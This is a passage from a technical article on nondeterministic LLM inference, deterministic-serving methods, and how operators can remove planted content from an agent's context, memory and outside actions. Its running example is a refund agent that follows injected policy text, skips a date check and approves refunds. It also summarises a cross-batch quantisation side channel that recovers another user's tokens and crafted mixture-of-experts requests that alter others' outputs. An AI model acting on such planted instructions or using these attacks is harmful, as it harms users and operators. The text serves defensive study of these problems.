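Switching between GPU types changed the gap by a median of 0.063 in BF16. Roughly 0.6% of positions have a gap smaller than that, and only half of the shifts go in the direction that changes the choice, so $p$ is about 0.003. Over 500 tokens, this gives a 78% chance that the outputs differ. Cooper and colleagues used a fuller version of this calculation, and its predictions were typically about 1.5 times the measured rates.

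The measurements cover three models and four sets of questions. When the same problems were run on different types of GPU, 31–100% of them produced different text. On a single type of GPU, where only the composition of batches varied, 6–25% of comparisons differed in ten of the twelve combinations of model and question set, and none differed in the other two.

Yuan and colleagues measured how this affects scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding on two types of GPU, with two or four GPUs and batches of 8, 16 or 32, for a total of twelve configurations. The table shows the standard deviation across those configurations in BF16. AIME'24 and MATH500 are sets of mathematics problems.

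| Model | Accuracy on AIME'24 (points) | Accuracy on MATH500 (points) | Answer length on AIME'24 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 1.04 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 1.59 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 119 |

The 9-point figure amounts to only about three answers, because AIME'24 has just 30 problems, and the same model varied by only one point on MATH500. The differences in length are more striking. The two DeepSeek models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so an early difference has far more text in which to grow. Agents also produce long outputs, and they act on them. Hydari and Iqbal point out that one changed token can turn an order lookup into an escalation, after which the agent receives a different tool result and continues from there.

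Higher precision makes outputs diverge much less often. With the first DeepSeek model on MATH500, more than 90% of problems produced different outputs across the configurations in BF16, but only 2.2% did in FP32. Because FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time, Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and keeps divergence below 3.4%.

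LayerCast makes the tokens match more often, but it doesn't make the numbers identical. When Cooper and colleagues tested its matrix multiplications on two types of GPU, a request's results changed in every batch larger than one. They also found that ten times more precision gives about a tenth as many changed tokens, and found no level of precision at which the changes stop. LayerCast would therefore suit an operator who wants repeatable answers, but not one who needs a bitwise identical state.

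### When the content of other requests matters

In all these cases, other requests affect a result through the size of the batch, and their content usually makes no difference. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) tested this on text classifiers by changing the other examples in a batch while keeping the batch's shape fixed. The results were bitwise identical in full precision and in BF16, and changed only with dynamic 8-bit quantisation.

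Quantisation saves memory and time by rounding numbers to a small set of evenly spaced values. With 8 bits there are 256 of them, and the spacing is

$$\alpha=\frac{\max(X)-\min(X)}{255}$$

"Dynamic" means the software computes $\alpha$ from the data $X$ as it runs. If $X$ covers the whole batch, one request can change the rounding of all the others. For example, if the values in a request run from 0 to 2.55, the spacing is 0.01 and the software stores 0.34 exactly. If another user's request in the batch contains 25.5, the spacing grows to 0.1 and the software stores 0.34 as 0.3.

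*Quantamination* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) found that some widely used software shares the spacing in this way. vLLM does so by default when it converts a model to FP8, an 8-bit format, while loading it, and so do the dynamic quantisation tools in PyTorch and ONNX Runtime. Most 8-bit modes in language-model servers compute a separate spacing for each token, which removes the effect.

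The text of one request can change the numbers for another request in the same batch enough to reveal what the other user wrote. Foerster and colleagues put an attacker's request and a victim's in a batch of two and recorded the log-probability of the attacker's top token at each step. They then tried candidate tokens in the victim's place until the log-probability matched. This recovered 99.6–100% of the victim's tokens in the runs that finished within four hours. The models had at most 135 million parameters, and a busy server would add noise.

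Mixture-of-experts models provide another route. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Some servers limit how many tokens an expert accepts at once. He, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity-Aware Inference*, write the limit as

$$C=\gamma\,\frac{tk}{n}$$

where $t$ is the number of tokens in the batch, $k$ is how many of the $n$ experts each token uses, and $\gamma$ sets how far an expert may exceed the average load. With 64 tokens that each use two of eight experts, the average load is 16, and $\gamma=1.5$ gives a limit of 24. If 30 tokens need the same expert, six have to go without it.

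The rule for choosing those six strongly affects accuracy. At $\gamma=1.5$, average accuracy on eight benchmarks fell from 64.0% to 55.1% when the experts kept the first tokens in the batch, but only to 63.1% when they kept the tokens with the highest router scores. He and colleagues call the second rule stable because shuffling the batch does not affect which tokens are kept. The batch's content still does, since a token can lose its place to higher-scoring tokens from someone else's request. These figures measure the overall accuracy lost by dropping tokens, not how often a change in the other requests alters a particular answer.

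An attacker can exploit such limits. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) shows that crafted requests can change a model's prediction for another user in the same batch. Many current models avoid this problem by running without a limit, as He and colleagues note.

However, some new methods for speeding up mixture-of-experts models similarly make a token's experts depend on the rest of its batch. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) first gives each token a minimum set of experts, then adds others that the rest of the batch is already using. *BASE* (2026) loads a limited number of experts, chosen according to the needs of the whole batch. Even a router that treats each token separately can magnify rounding errors. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) explains that a tiny numerical difference can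 send a token to a different expert, which changes its computation much more than rounding alone would.

Running the contaminated session and a clean reference in the same batch, as a tester naturally might, can compromise a removal test. If the server shares quantisation or expert limits across the batch, the removed text could influence the reference, even though it is not in the reference's context.

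### What a match or a mismatch can prove

Suppose the operator repairs the refund agent by replaying the suffix and then compares it with a fresh model given the same edited text. If the logits differ, the cause may be a trace of the planted sentences, but it may equally be a different batch size, another type of GPU, or the boundary between the cached prefix and the replayed suffix. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that any trace remains.

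The text itself may also differ unnoticed. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama-3.2's standard prompt template inserts the current date. When their experiments ran past midnight, the date change alone caused up to 37.6% of prompts to give different outputs on different GPUs.

A fairer test would include several clean runs to measure how much they vary without any removal. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to checking whether a provider ran the right model. It first measures the variation between correct runs, then allows for it. But such a test can miss leftover influence that is smaller than the ordinary variation.

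Matching tokens are weak evidence that an agent never saw the removed content. According to *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), running a prompt alone instead of in a batch of 50 moved the most affected logit by 0.28 on average but changed the greedy token for only 1.0% of prompts. Residue from removed content that moved the logits by a similar amount would usually leave the greedy token unchanged too.

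A longer output gives a trace of the removed text more chances to change a token, but a test can still miss it. Suppose the trace shifts the gap between the top two logits by 0.1 at every position, up or down with equal probability. On Cooper and colleagues' figures, this would change about one greedy token in 200. A test comparing 200 tokens would find no difference more than a third of the time.

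Residue can change an agent's behaviour considerably without changing its greedy choice. Suppose residue raised the logit for escalating in Hydari and Iqbal's support agent from 1.35 to 2.35. With greedy decoding, the agent would still look up the order every time, because the logit for looking it up is 2.5. With sampling, it would escalate in 41% of runs instead of 20%. Comparing the logits would expose a shift that large, but a shift of 0.2 could be mistaken for an effect of batching unless the operator ran both agents on software that fixes the order of every sum.

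## Making inference repeatable bit for bit

If a server always produced the same bits from the same text, any difference between a repaired agent and a clean one would come from the removed text or from a software bug. Repeatability eliminates the background variation that could hide a trace of that text. It doesn't remove the trace, because a repeatable server reproduces a contaminated cache as exactly as a clean one.

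### One order of addition for every batch size

Thinking Machines wrote kernels that add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Most steps in a model treat each number separately, so batching can't affect them. Only RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention add up long lists of numbers, so only they need these kernels.

RMSNorm is the rescaling step inside each layer. For a token whose hidden state has $d$ entries $x_1,\dots,x_d$, it computes

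$$y_i=\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}x_j^2}}\;g_i$$

where $g_i$ is a trained weight. Only the sum of squares depends on the order of addition. The batch-invariant kernel gives each token's whole sum to one core. When there are fewer tokens than cores, the extra cores stay idle. This rarely costs much, because a small batch finishes quickly anyway.

For matrix multiplication, the kernel divides the output into rectangular tiles, and one core computes every sum in a tile from start to finish. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers has only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, so 50 of the 114 cores on the H100 GPUs that Gond and colleagues used would be idle. Ordinary libraries would split each sum among several cores in this case (split-K), but the batch-invariant kernel uses one tile size and one hardware instruction for every batch.

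Thinking Machines put the resulting loss at about 20% of the speed of Nvidia's standard library, but Gond and colleagues measured a 63% drop in peak speed with the same kernels on one of Llama-3.1-8B's matrices.

### Attention and the way a sequence is cut

Attention also has to give the same result however the software splits the sequence. In the earlier example, a kernel used five blocks for 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones, but only four for all 128 together. The software can get four blocks every time by writing the keys and values for the 48 new tokens into the cache before attention starts, then treating all 128 as one list.

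Decode needs a further change. Processing one new token against a long cache would leave most cores idle, so attention kernels usually split the keys between several cores (split-KV). The usual method fixes the number of splits. With four splits, if the model processes token 1,000 by itself, as it does in decode, the splits end after tokens 250, 500 and 750. If it processes the same token as part of a 1,200-token prefill, they end after tokens 300, 600 and 900, and the rounding can differ.

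The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of each split instead. With splits of 256, token 1,000 always gets groups of 256, 256, 256 and 232 keys, and a longer sequence has more splits.

These changes provide *slicing invariance*, so a sequence produces the same bits however the software splits it. Thinking Machines treats this as part of batch invariance and requires the additions for token 1,000 to happen in the same order whether the cache already holds 999 tokens or none. Other methods for repeatable inference prevent the rest of the batch from affecting a request's results but don't provide slicing invariance, which matters for removal.

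### What the fixed order costs

Thinking Machines timed Qwen3-8B on one GPU as it wrote 1,000 sequences of about 100 tokens each. vLLM took 26 seconds with its default kernels, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel, which is 62% slower than the default. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), SGLang's version of the deterministic kernels slows inference by 34% on average.

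Later measurements on larger models are less favourable. In *CORUN*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) timed one decode step for 32 requests of different lengths. It took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels and 88.4 with batch-invariant ones, and matrix multiplication caused most of the increase. Over whole workloads, batch-invariant kernels produced up to 74% fewer tokens per second.

This slowdown affects every request in a batch, even if only one needs repeatable output. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together on SGLang and got 931 tokens per second in ordinary mode. When one of the 11 needed repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to 415 tokens per second.

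### LLM-42 decodes first and checks afterwards

In January 2026, Gond and colleagues described LLM-42, which keeps the fast kernels for most of the work. Most standard kernels are position-invariant, which means they produce the same output bits for a request in any slot of a batch, as long as the batch's shape is fixed. LLM-42 relies on this property and works in five steps.

1. The server prefills the prompt without mixing in other requests arbitrarily, so the result is repeatable.
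2. It decodes a run of candidate tokens with ordinary kernels, in whatever batch happens to be running.
3. It feeds the candidates back through the same model in one pass of fixed size, adding dummy tokens if the text ends early.
4. It keeps the candidates up to the first mismatch, adds the token that the checking pass produced at that point, and discards the rest.
5. It overwrites the cache entries from step 2 with those from the checking pass.

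Suppose the refund agent's next three candidate tokens are "approve", "the" and "refund", and the checking pass produces "approve" and then "this". The server keeps "approve this", drops "refund" and continues decoding from there. Every pass therefore adds at least one repeatable token. Step 5 is still needed when all the tokens match, because the fast cache entries may differ in their last bits and could change a later token.

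A larger checking window makes better use of the GPU but wastes more work after a mismatch. On Llama-3.1-8B, recomputed tokens added 7% with a window of 32 tokens and 46% with a window of 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check small windows from several requests in one pass. More than half of the requests never needed a correction.

Customers choose determinism with a setting on each request. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second when one needed determinism. When every request needed it, LLM-42 was still faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight offline workloads and 6% slower in the other.

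Zhao and colleagues, who developed a competing method, got a worse result for LLM-42, which was slower than batch-invariant kernels when all requests needed determinism. The checking pass rejected 18% of candidate tokens on Qwen3-8B, 24% on Qwen3-32B and 45% on the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. They suggest that the router's sensitivity to rounding explains the 45% rate. LLM-42 therefore looks best suited to servers where few requests need repeatable output.

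### CoRun fixes the shape of the batch

Zhao and colleagues' method, CoRun (August 2026), controls the shape of every batch in advance, so it needs no check afterwards. Each prompt goes through prefill alone, at its natural length or in chunks of fixed size. Decode always uses the same batch size, 256 in their tests, with padding in empty slots. During decode, attention does not split the keys, and multiple GPUs combine their results in a fixed order. Each request also has its own random-number generator, so moving it to another slot doesn't change the sampled tokens.

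CoRun relies on position invariance to make matrix multiplication and RMSNorm repeatable, so it can use standard kernels for both. The decode step took 32.6 milliseconds with CoRun, compared with 19.4 with standard kernels and 88.4 with batch-invariant ones. Across three large models, CoRun's throughput was 15–324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

Zhao and colleagues state the guarantee as an equation. Let $Y$ be the output for prompt $x$ and random seed $s$, let $C$ be the other requests, $p$ the slot and $a$ the order of arrival. Then

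$$Y(x,s;C,p,a)=Y(x,s;C',p',a')$$

for any other requests, slot and order of arrival. They prove it one token at a time. Prefill alone gives the same cache in both runs. If the two runs match before a decode step, batches of the same shape give the same logits, the same random draw picks the same token, and the runs still match afterwards.

The proof assumes that no request's values enter another request's calculation. Quantisation scales or expert limits that a server shares across a batch would break this assumption. The experimental check covered only 32 prompts per model, each run alone and in a batch of 32, with up to eight output tokens. All tokens and their log-probabilities matched exactly.

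CoRun works poorly on a lightly loaded server. With one active request, it was slower than batch-invariant kernels when the batch had more than 64 slots. Prompts also have to queue for prefill. When 256 requests arrived at once in one test, CoRun spent the first 30 seconds on prefill and decoded nothing.

### Matching results across different numbers of GPUs

Neither LLM-42 nor CoRun guarantees the same result when the number of GPUs changes. Large models often use tensor parallelism, which divides each layer's matrices among several GPUs. In some of these multiplications, each of $C$ GPUs computes part of every sum, and the server then adds the parts:

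$$XW=\sum_{i=1}^{C}X_iW_i$$

Suppose one GPU adds eight terms, $a$ to $h$, from left to right. With two GPUs, one adds $a$ to $d$, the other adds $e$ to $h$, and the server adds the two results. This changes the grouping, so the rounding can change too, even if the batch stays the same.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, use a fixed tree:

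$$\big((a+b)+(c+d)\big)+\big((e+f)+(g+h)\big)$$

With two GPUs, each computes half of the tree, and with four, each computes one pair. The additions are the same in every case, and only the devices that perform them change.

They ran each problem in 12 configurations, with one, two, four or eight GPUs and three batch sizes. On AIME'24 problems, Qwen3-8B produced 12 different outputs per problem with ordinary kernels and 7.87 on average with batch-invariant kernels. With the tree-based kernels added, all 12 configurations gave the same output. Using both kinds of kernel made responses 22–63% slower than ordinary inference in a test on four GPUs.

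### Kernels that lose the property

All these methods depend on the details of individual kernels, and AI agents now write some of them. In *God Does Not Play Dice*, Bao, Wang and Chen (2026) examined 131 released kernels written by agents. Batch invariance was a meaningful requirement for 83 of them, and 19 of those violated it, including at least half of the relevant attention kernels.

One of the faulty kernels calculates its number of splits from the batch size. For a long context, its formula gives 64 splits to a request that runs alone and 5 to the same request in a batch of 16 similar ones. The kernel would pass an ordinary correctness test, which allows small numerical differences.

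Bao and colleagues built BIEvolve, an add-on that rejects such kernels while an agent is still developing them. It searches a kernel's source code for settings that depend on the batch, then runs the kernel in several batches and compares the results bit by bit. With BIEvolve, the share of batch-invariant kernels rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the kernels kept 91.8% of their speed advantage.

Of 100 kernels with confirmed violations, running the kernel in a few batches caught 55, inspecting the code caught 83, and doing both caught 92. An operator who has only run a few comparisons therefore has limited grounds for calling a server deterministic.

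### Support in current software

vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as a beta. An operator turns it on for a whole server with one setting. An older version of vLLM's page required Nvidia's H- or B-series GPUs, while the current one also covers older Nvidia GPUs and some AMD and Intel hardware. The list of tested models includes DeepSeek-V3 and R1, gpt-oss-120b, and several sizes of Qwen3 and Llama 3. vLLM also fixes the order in which GPUs combine results under tensor parallelism, but warns that the guarantee doesn't yet cover some unusual matrix sizes.

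SGLang also has a server-wide deterministic mode. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* page lists six attention programs that support it, up from three in an earlier version of the page. Both vLLM and SGLang allow sampling with a fixed seed.

Zhao and colleagues report that the developers of DeepSeek-V4, an open model, use deterministic execution for debugging, studying stability and making later training reproducible. Customers of a commercial API have less control. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) report in *Stochastic CHAOS* that OpenAI has offered a seed setting and an identifier that helps customers notice changes to its systems, but promised only "mostly consistent" output.

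### The objection to determinism

Joshi and colleagues argue that deterministic inference should not be the norm. A language model defines a distribution over many possible answers, and a single fixed answer hides the rest. A safety test that runs each prompt once could miss a dangerous reply that appears in one run out of a hundred.

To support this, they tested 17 models on four language tasks, then reworded the questions and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. They compared using a single greedy answer with taking a majority vote over ten sampled answers. Claude kept 79–82% of its accuracy with the greedy answer and 85–91% with the vote.

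This is a good argument against relying on one greedy answer, but not against repeatable arithmetic. According to Gond and colleagues, SGLang's deterministic mode samples by computing noise from the seed, adding it to the logits and picking the token with the highest total. An evaluator can use ten seeds, get ten different answers, and reproduce any of them later. The experiment also compares ten runs with one, so some of the improvement may come from voting.

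Joshi and colleagues call deterministic modes indispensable for debugging, regression testing and some kinds of reinforcement learning, but they object to making determinism the default. LLM-42 addresses much of this objection by letting determinism be set for individual requests, so other customers' requests stay on the fast path without any checking.

### Which guarantee removal needs

A server that passes every test of repeating the same request may still be unsuitable for checking a removal, because the repaired agent and the clean one may have processed the same text in different pieces.

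Suppose the refund agent's edited context is 900 tokens long. It has 400 tokens (prefilled at once, for simplicity) before the policy page, 400 tokens of genuine policy, a 50-token plan, a 20-token question and a 30-token answer. The 40 planted tokens that were removed had been in the middle of the policy page.

| Run | How the server processes the same 900 tokens |
|---|---|
| Repaired agent, with cached prefix | 400 at once; 200 as part of a 440-token page; 300 at once |
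| Fresh model given the edited text | 900 at once |
| Agent that read a clean page and wrote the same words | 400 at once; 400 at once; 50 singly; 20 at once; 30 singly |

The plan and the answer show the problem most clearly. The live agent decoded those 80 tokens one by one, but after a rollback the server prefills them in bulk. Batch invariance in the narrow sense ensures only that other people's requests don't change the results for these tokens.

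Even the kept prefix may not match. The content of the planted sentences can't have affected it, but their length could have. The server processed the top half of the page in a piece of 440 tokens instead of 400, and a kernel can add numbers in a different order when the length changes, which could alter the last bits of the prefix's entries. None of the sources tests this, but it follows from how ordinary kernels work.

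Slicing invariance solves both problems. Alternatively, the operator can make both runs follow the same schedule, most easily by discarding the whole cache and submitting the edited text as a new request. The clean model gets the same request, so any method that makes identical requests produce identical results is sufficient. The operator also has to clear or turn off the server's prefix cache, because the server would otherwise reuse the old entries.

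This full rebuild adds little computation when most of the context has to be recomputed anyway, as with the coding agent's 30,000-token suffix. But with 30,000 tokens before the passage and only 100 after it, a full rebuild processes 453 million token pairs in attention instead of 3 million, about 150 times as many.

A full rebuild also lets an operator leave determinism off until a removal is needed, then turn it on only for the rebuild and the reference run. Keeping the old prefix requires the server to have been deterministic when it processed that prefix, and an operator rarely knows in advance which session will need a removal.

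The third run in the table is harder to match without slicing invariance, because the operator would have to feed the agent's earlier output back one token at a time, as in a live session. At 32.6 milliseconds per decode step, 5,000 tokens would take 163 seconds.

Under the never-arrived standard, the operator returns to the point where the passage arrived and lets the agent write new replies. Both runs then decode those replies, so their schedules can match more easily. The random numbers must also match. With CoRun's generators, the contaminated refund session would already have used 80 draws for its plan and answer, so the operator would have to restore the generator's state from before the plan.

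### How the methods compare

The last two columns of this table are inferences from each method's stated guarantee, because none of the sources tests a removal. A full rebuild here means both runs process the whole edited text as a new request.

| Method | What may change without affecting the bits | Enough for a full rebuild? | Enough with a kept prefix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' kernels | Batch size and slicing | Yes | Yes, by design |
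| SGLang's deterministic mode | Batch size | Yes | Probably |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Batch size and order of requests | Yes | Probably, but not promised |
| Tree-based kernels with batch-invariant ones | Batch size and number of GPUs | Yes | Probably |
| CoRun | Other requests, slot and order of arrival | Yes | Not covered |
| LLM-42 | Other requests | Yes | No |

The best evidence for slicing invariance comes from reinforcement learning, where one program generates text token by token and another trains the model on it, normally processing the finished text in one pass. Thinking Machines measured no divergence between the two programs' probabilities when both used batch-invariant kernels. Zhang and colleagues got identical probabilities for every token even though the generating program spread the model over four GPUs and the training program did not. These experiments compared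 probabilities instead of cache entries, but a difference in the cache would probably have changed some later probabilities.

The evidence for SGLang is indirect. LMSYS reports that SGLang's deterministic mode works with chunked prefill and prefix caching. How much of a prompt is already cached depends on earlier traffic, so output can be repeatable only if cached and freshly computed prefixes give the same result. Earlier SGLang documentation listed one attention program, FlashInfer, as incompatible with prefix caching in this mode, so operators should check that the program they use is compatible.

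vLLM has a test that compares decode with prefill, but excludes one tested model from it because of the way that model limits attention to recent tokens. A bug report shows why such tests matter. monishver11, in *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, personal notes written with Claude's help, describes a test in which vLLM processed the same text four tokens at a time and one token at a time. Batch-invariant mode was on, but on L4 GPUs the outputs sometimes diverged, in one case at token 33.

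Two operations were not using the deterministic kernels. The final multiplication that produces the logits still used the ordinary kernel, and a compiler had replaced the RMSNorm kernel with its own. vLLM's main determinism tests had missed the second fault because they ran without the compiler on that hardware. The test passed consistently after monishver11 corrected both. On A100 GPUs, all 20 runs had matched. An operator checking a removal on the L4 server could easily have mistaken the differences this bug caused for a trace of the removed text.

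CoRun's guarantee covers two submissions of the same complete prompt, but not a change in how much of that prompt is already cached. CoRun prefills each prompt at its natural length, so a suffix replayed after a kept prefix has a different shape from the same suffix in a full prefill.

Gond and colleagues state that prefill and decode add numbers in different orders in LLM-42, so the system does not reuse cached prefixes between turns or requests. This makes long conversations slower, but it suits removal under the edited-text standard because LLM-42 has to process an edited transcript from the beginning, as it would for a fresh model.

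### Conditions that have to stay the same

CoRun's guarantee applies only if the model weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and the way the model is split across GPUs all stay the same. Thinking Machines warns that a different GPU or software version may give different bits. The tree-based kernels remove the restriction on the number of GPUs, but Zhang and colleagues list the type of GPU as a separate source of variation and leave quantised models, which store numbers in fewer bits, to future work.

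An agent session can last for hours, during which the operator may upgrade the software or move the session to another machine. The old prefix then comes from one setup and the replayed suffix from another, and the combined context may not match a clean run on either setup. The operator can still get an exact match by rebuilding the whole context on one setup and running the clean reference there too. To know when a rebuild is needed, the operator has to record the weights, hardware, software versions and GPU layout for every part of the session.

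## What remains in the agent's own words, memory and actions

Suppose the operator cuts the planted sentences from the refund page and rebuilds the whole context on a deterministic server, and the result is bitwise identical to the context of a fresh model given the same edited text. The repair meets the edited-text standard at the strictest grade but fails the never-arrived standard, because both contexts still contain the plan to skip the date check.

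The cached vectors now hold nothing that the visible text does not put there. The remaining influence is in what the agent wrote and did, and some of it has left the context:

| Carrier | In the refund case | What it takes to clean |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | "Keep the kettle" | Write a new reply, though the customer has read the old one |
| Reasoning text | The plan to skip the date check | Discard it and let the agent plan again |
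| Summaries | "Policy: approve every refund" | Summarise again from a clean transcript |
| Long-term memory | A note that later sessions will load | Find the note and everything written by sessions that read it |
| Messages to other agents | Telling a warehouse agent to expect no return | Roll back the other agents too |
| Changed files | An order record marked "refund approved" | Restore the old version without losing unrelated edits |
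| Sent requests | A payment order to the bank | Send another request that reverses it, if one exists |

### How far earlier words steer later ones

Yao and colleagues' agent mostly kept acting on its notes after losing the preference they were based on, though an agent could in principle reread its own bad plan and reject it.

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested ways to restore a model's normal answers after a conversation that pressed a false claim on it. Deleting or truncating the history worked in all 14 test pairs, a reconstruction of the facts in 12, and a neutral summary in 11. Withdrawing the claim or asking the model to check itself often failed while the history stayed in place. The sample is small, but the results suggest that even a summary meant to be neutral can carry over influence from the original conversation.

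A model's own earlier replies can bias its later answers even without an attacker. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) studied six models that answer questions about videos over several turns. Deleting the model's earlier replies and regenerating the last answer raised accuracy in all six, by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points. The study found that wrong earlier replies biased later answers, an effect that *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) calls context pollution.

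*Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026) is the closest test of removing a source while keeping what an agent wrote after reading it. Chains of three agents judged whether each of 32 Taiwanese officials should lose office in a recall vote, on a scale from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). Every agent had the same official evidence, but only the first also saw ten genuine social-media comments, most of which favoured recall. It then passed its verdict, confidence and written reason to the next agent.

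Compared with chains that had no comments, the first agent's verdict shifted by 0.171, the second's by 0.105 and the third's by 0.078. Nearly half of the shift remained after two handoffs, although neither of the later agents saw the comments. Most of the effect passed through the written reason. The later agents drifted from their model's own verdict on the official evidence by 0.097 when they received the full message, 0.067 with only the reason, and 0.021 with only the verdict and confidence.

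Only 4.9% of the first agents' reasons restated a claim from the comments, so searching the text for those claims would have missed the rest. The other 95.1% came with an average shift of 0.147, and their tone was more negative than without the comments. An operator who removes a passage and then searches the agent's notes for its wording could easily miss notes like these.

The decline along the chain may not occur when a single agent rereads its own plan. Hsu and colleagues found that an agent repeated a received verdict 76% of the time when it came from the same model and 53% when it came from a different one. They tested one political topic in one language, so the rates could easily differ for other topics or languages.

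An operator could delete everything the agent wrote after the bad passage, sometimes with little harm. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* found that 36.4% of user turns in real conversations made sense without any history, and that answers stayed about as good when one-sentence summaries replaced the model's earlier turns. But many turns refer back to earlier ones. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) gives the example of a support agent that loses its earlier replies and recommends the same restart twice. If the refund customer writes "fine, do that", an agent without its replies has no record of what "that" refers to.

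### Returning to the point before the passage arrived

The full remedy is to rerun the agent from before the contamination. Earlier, $R_t$ stood for the agent's whole state after step $t$, and the unwanted content $z$ arrived in the input $o_\tau$. The operator then has to:

1. Restore the saved state $R_{\tau-1}$, including memory, files and the random-number generator.
2. Discard everything produced since then that depends on $z$, wherever it is.
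3. Supply $o_\tau$ again without $z$.
4. Run the agent forward with the later inputs unchanged.

Within one context, step 2 covers every token the agent has written since $z$ arrived, because the model could attend to $z$ while writing each one. Only work done outside that context can stay, such as a stock check by another agent that received nothing derived from the page. To keep such work, the software needs a record of what each agent read.

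Saved states make this practical. *ElephantAgent* (2026) planted a notice in an agent's input in ten trials. The notice persisted every time in the ordinary version of the agent. In the protected version, all ten recoveries returned to the last checkpoint before the notice and made the contaminated state unusable. But ElephantAgent does not protect workspace files, so a file the agent had written under the notice's influence could bring the notice back later.

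Some rollback tools deliberately keep information from the steps they undo. The system in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) returns an agent to an earlier state with "a lesson about what went wrong", and *AgentRewind* (2026) keeps a memory of abandoned attempts. This helps an agent avoid repeating a mistake, but it breaks the never-arrived standard. A lesson such as "ignore the order to approve all refunds" repeats the planted instruction, and if $z$ was a password, the lesson might contain it.

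### Where the rerun departs from a clean run

Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint does not undo its actions in the outside world, and can lead the agent to repeat them. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that sends a bank transfer before its software restores an earlier checkpoint. The agent then makes the transfer again, and because the model writes a new reference number, the bank treats it as a new payment. ACRFence keeps a log of irreversible actions so that, after a restore, the software can return the recorded result instead of repeating the action.

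Other systems try to reverse the action. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes Planarian, which records a compensating action for each remote change and carries these out on rollback. This works only if a compensating action exists and succeeds. Even then, the shop might reclaim the refund, but the customer's bank statement would show two entries where a clean run would have left none. None of the recovery systems compared in the study removes the need to reconcile effects already released to outside services. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, calls the ability to undo such effects the rarest kind of rollback.

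Tool results cause a subtler problem, whether an operator replays the results recorded in the original run or queries the tools again. Replay covers only calls that the contaminated agent made, so it has no result for the delivery date, which the refund agent never looked up. A new query returns the current state, which the contaminated run has already changed, so the order system may now show the kettle as refunded. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) warns that a perfectly restored checkpoint can continue from a mix of states and effects that "never coexisted in any valid history".

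Even in an unchanged world, an agent that samples its words could produce many different clean runs. Hydari and Iqbal's support agent, for instance, escalates in 20% of them. A rerun samples only one, so the operator can say that the agent now behaves as a clean agent might have, but not that it made the choice it would have made without the removed content. Reusing the old random seed doesn't help much, because the clean agent's plan will usually have a different length, and every later random draw will then apply to a different word.

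The operator can also distort the distribution by choosing among reruns. If the agent escalates in 20% of cases and the operator reruns each of those once and keeps the second result, escalations fall to 4%. In a proper rollback, the operator has to accept whatever the rerun produces.

Small differences between distributions take many runs to detect. If a trace of the planted text raised the escalation rate from 20% to 25%, the operator would need roughly 1,100 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

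### Facts that flow back from memory

Long-term memory can contaminate a context again after the repair. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, call this backflow. An agent stores a fact, later retrieves it into its context, and writes it into new notes. Further training may also put it into the model's weights. If the operator deletes only the notes, the model can reproduce the fact from its weights and store it again. Changing only the weights leaves the fact in the notes, and the next retrieval brings it back into the context.

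Their method, Synchronized Backflow Unlearning (SBU), begins with the memory. It puts the deleted entries on a blocklist that retrieval consults, then follows a graph showing which summaries and other notes came from which entries. For a set of deleted entries $D_F$, the dependent notes are

$$\mathrm{Dep}(D_F)=\{v : m \leadsto v \text{ for some } m\in D_F\}$$

where $m \leadsto v$ means that a chain of derivations leads from $m$ to $v$. The formal definition of the method removes all of these notes. The implementation removes a note only if no remaining entry supports it.

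Suppose the refund agent stored one entry about the planted policy and another about a genuine complaint, then wrote a summary of both. When the policy is removed, the implementation keeps the summary because the complaint still supports it, but the summary may still contain the instruction to approve every refund. The never-arrived standard requires a new summary written from the complaint alone.

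Mixed entries are difficult for other methods too. *memorywire* (2026) describes a test in which 30 hostile entries were added to an agent's memory. When the hostile instruction was embedded in an otherwise legitimate memory, no automatic method that spared the rest of the store removed any of these entries, because deleting the instruction also deleted the useful fact. The memorywire software sets such entries aside for a person to review.

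After cleaning the memory, SBU retrains the model as usual on the retained data, but on the deleted items it pushes the model's answers towards those of a randomly initialised network. Wang and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter medical model with a memory of 2,000 entries. The table shows the results after deleting 100 exam questions. The last column gives the AUC of an attack for detecting whether the model had been exposed to an item, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

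| Version | Correct on deleted questions | Correct on new questions | Attack AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
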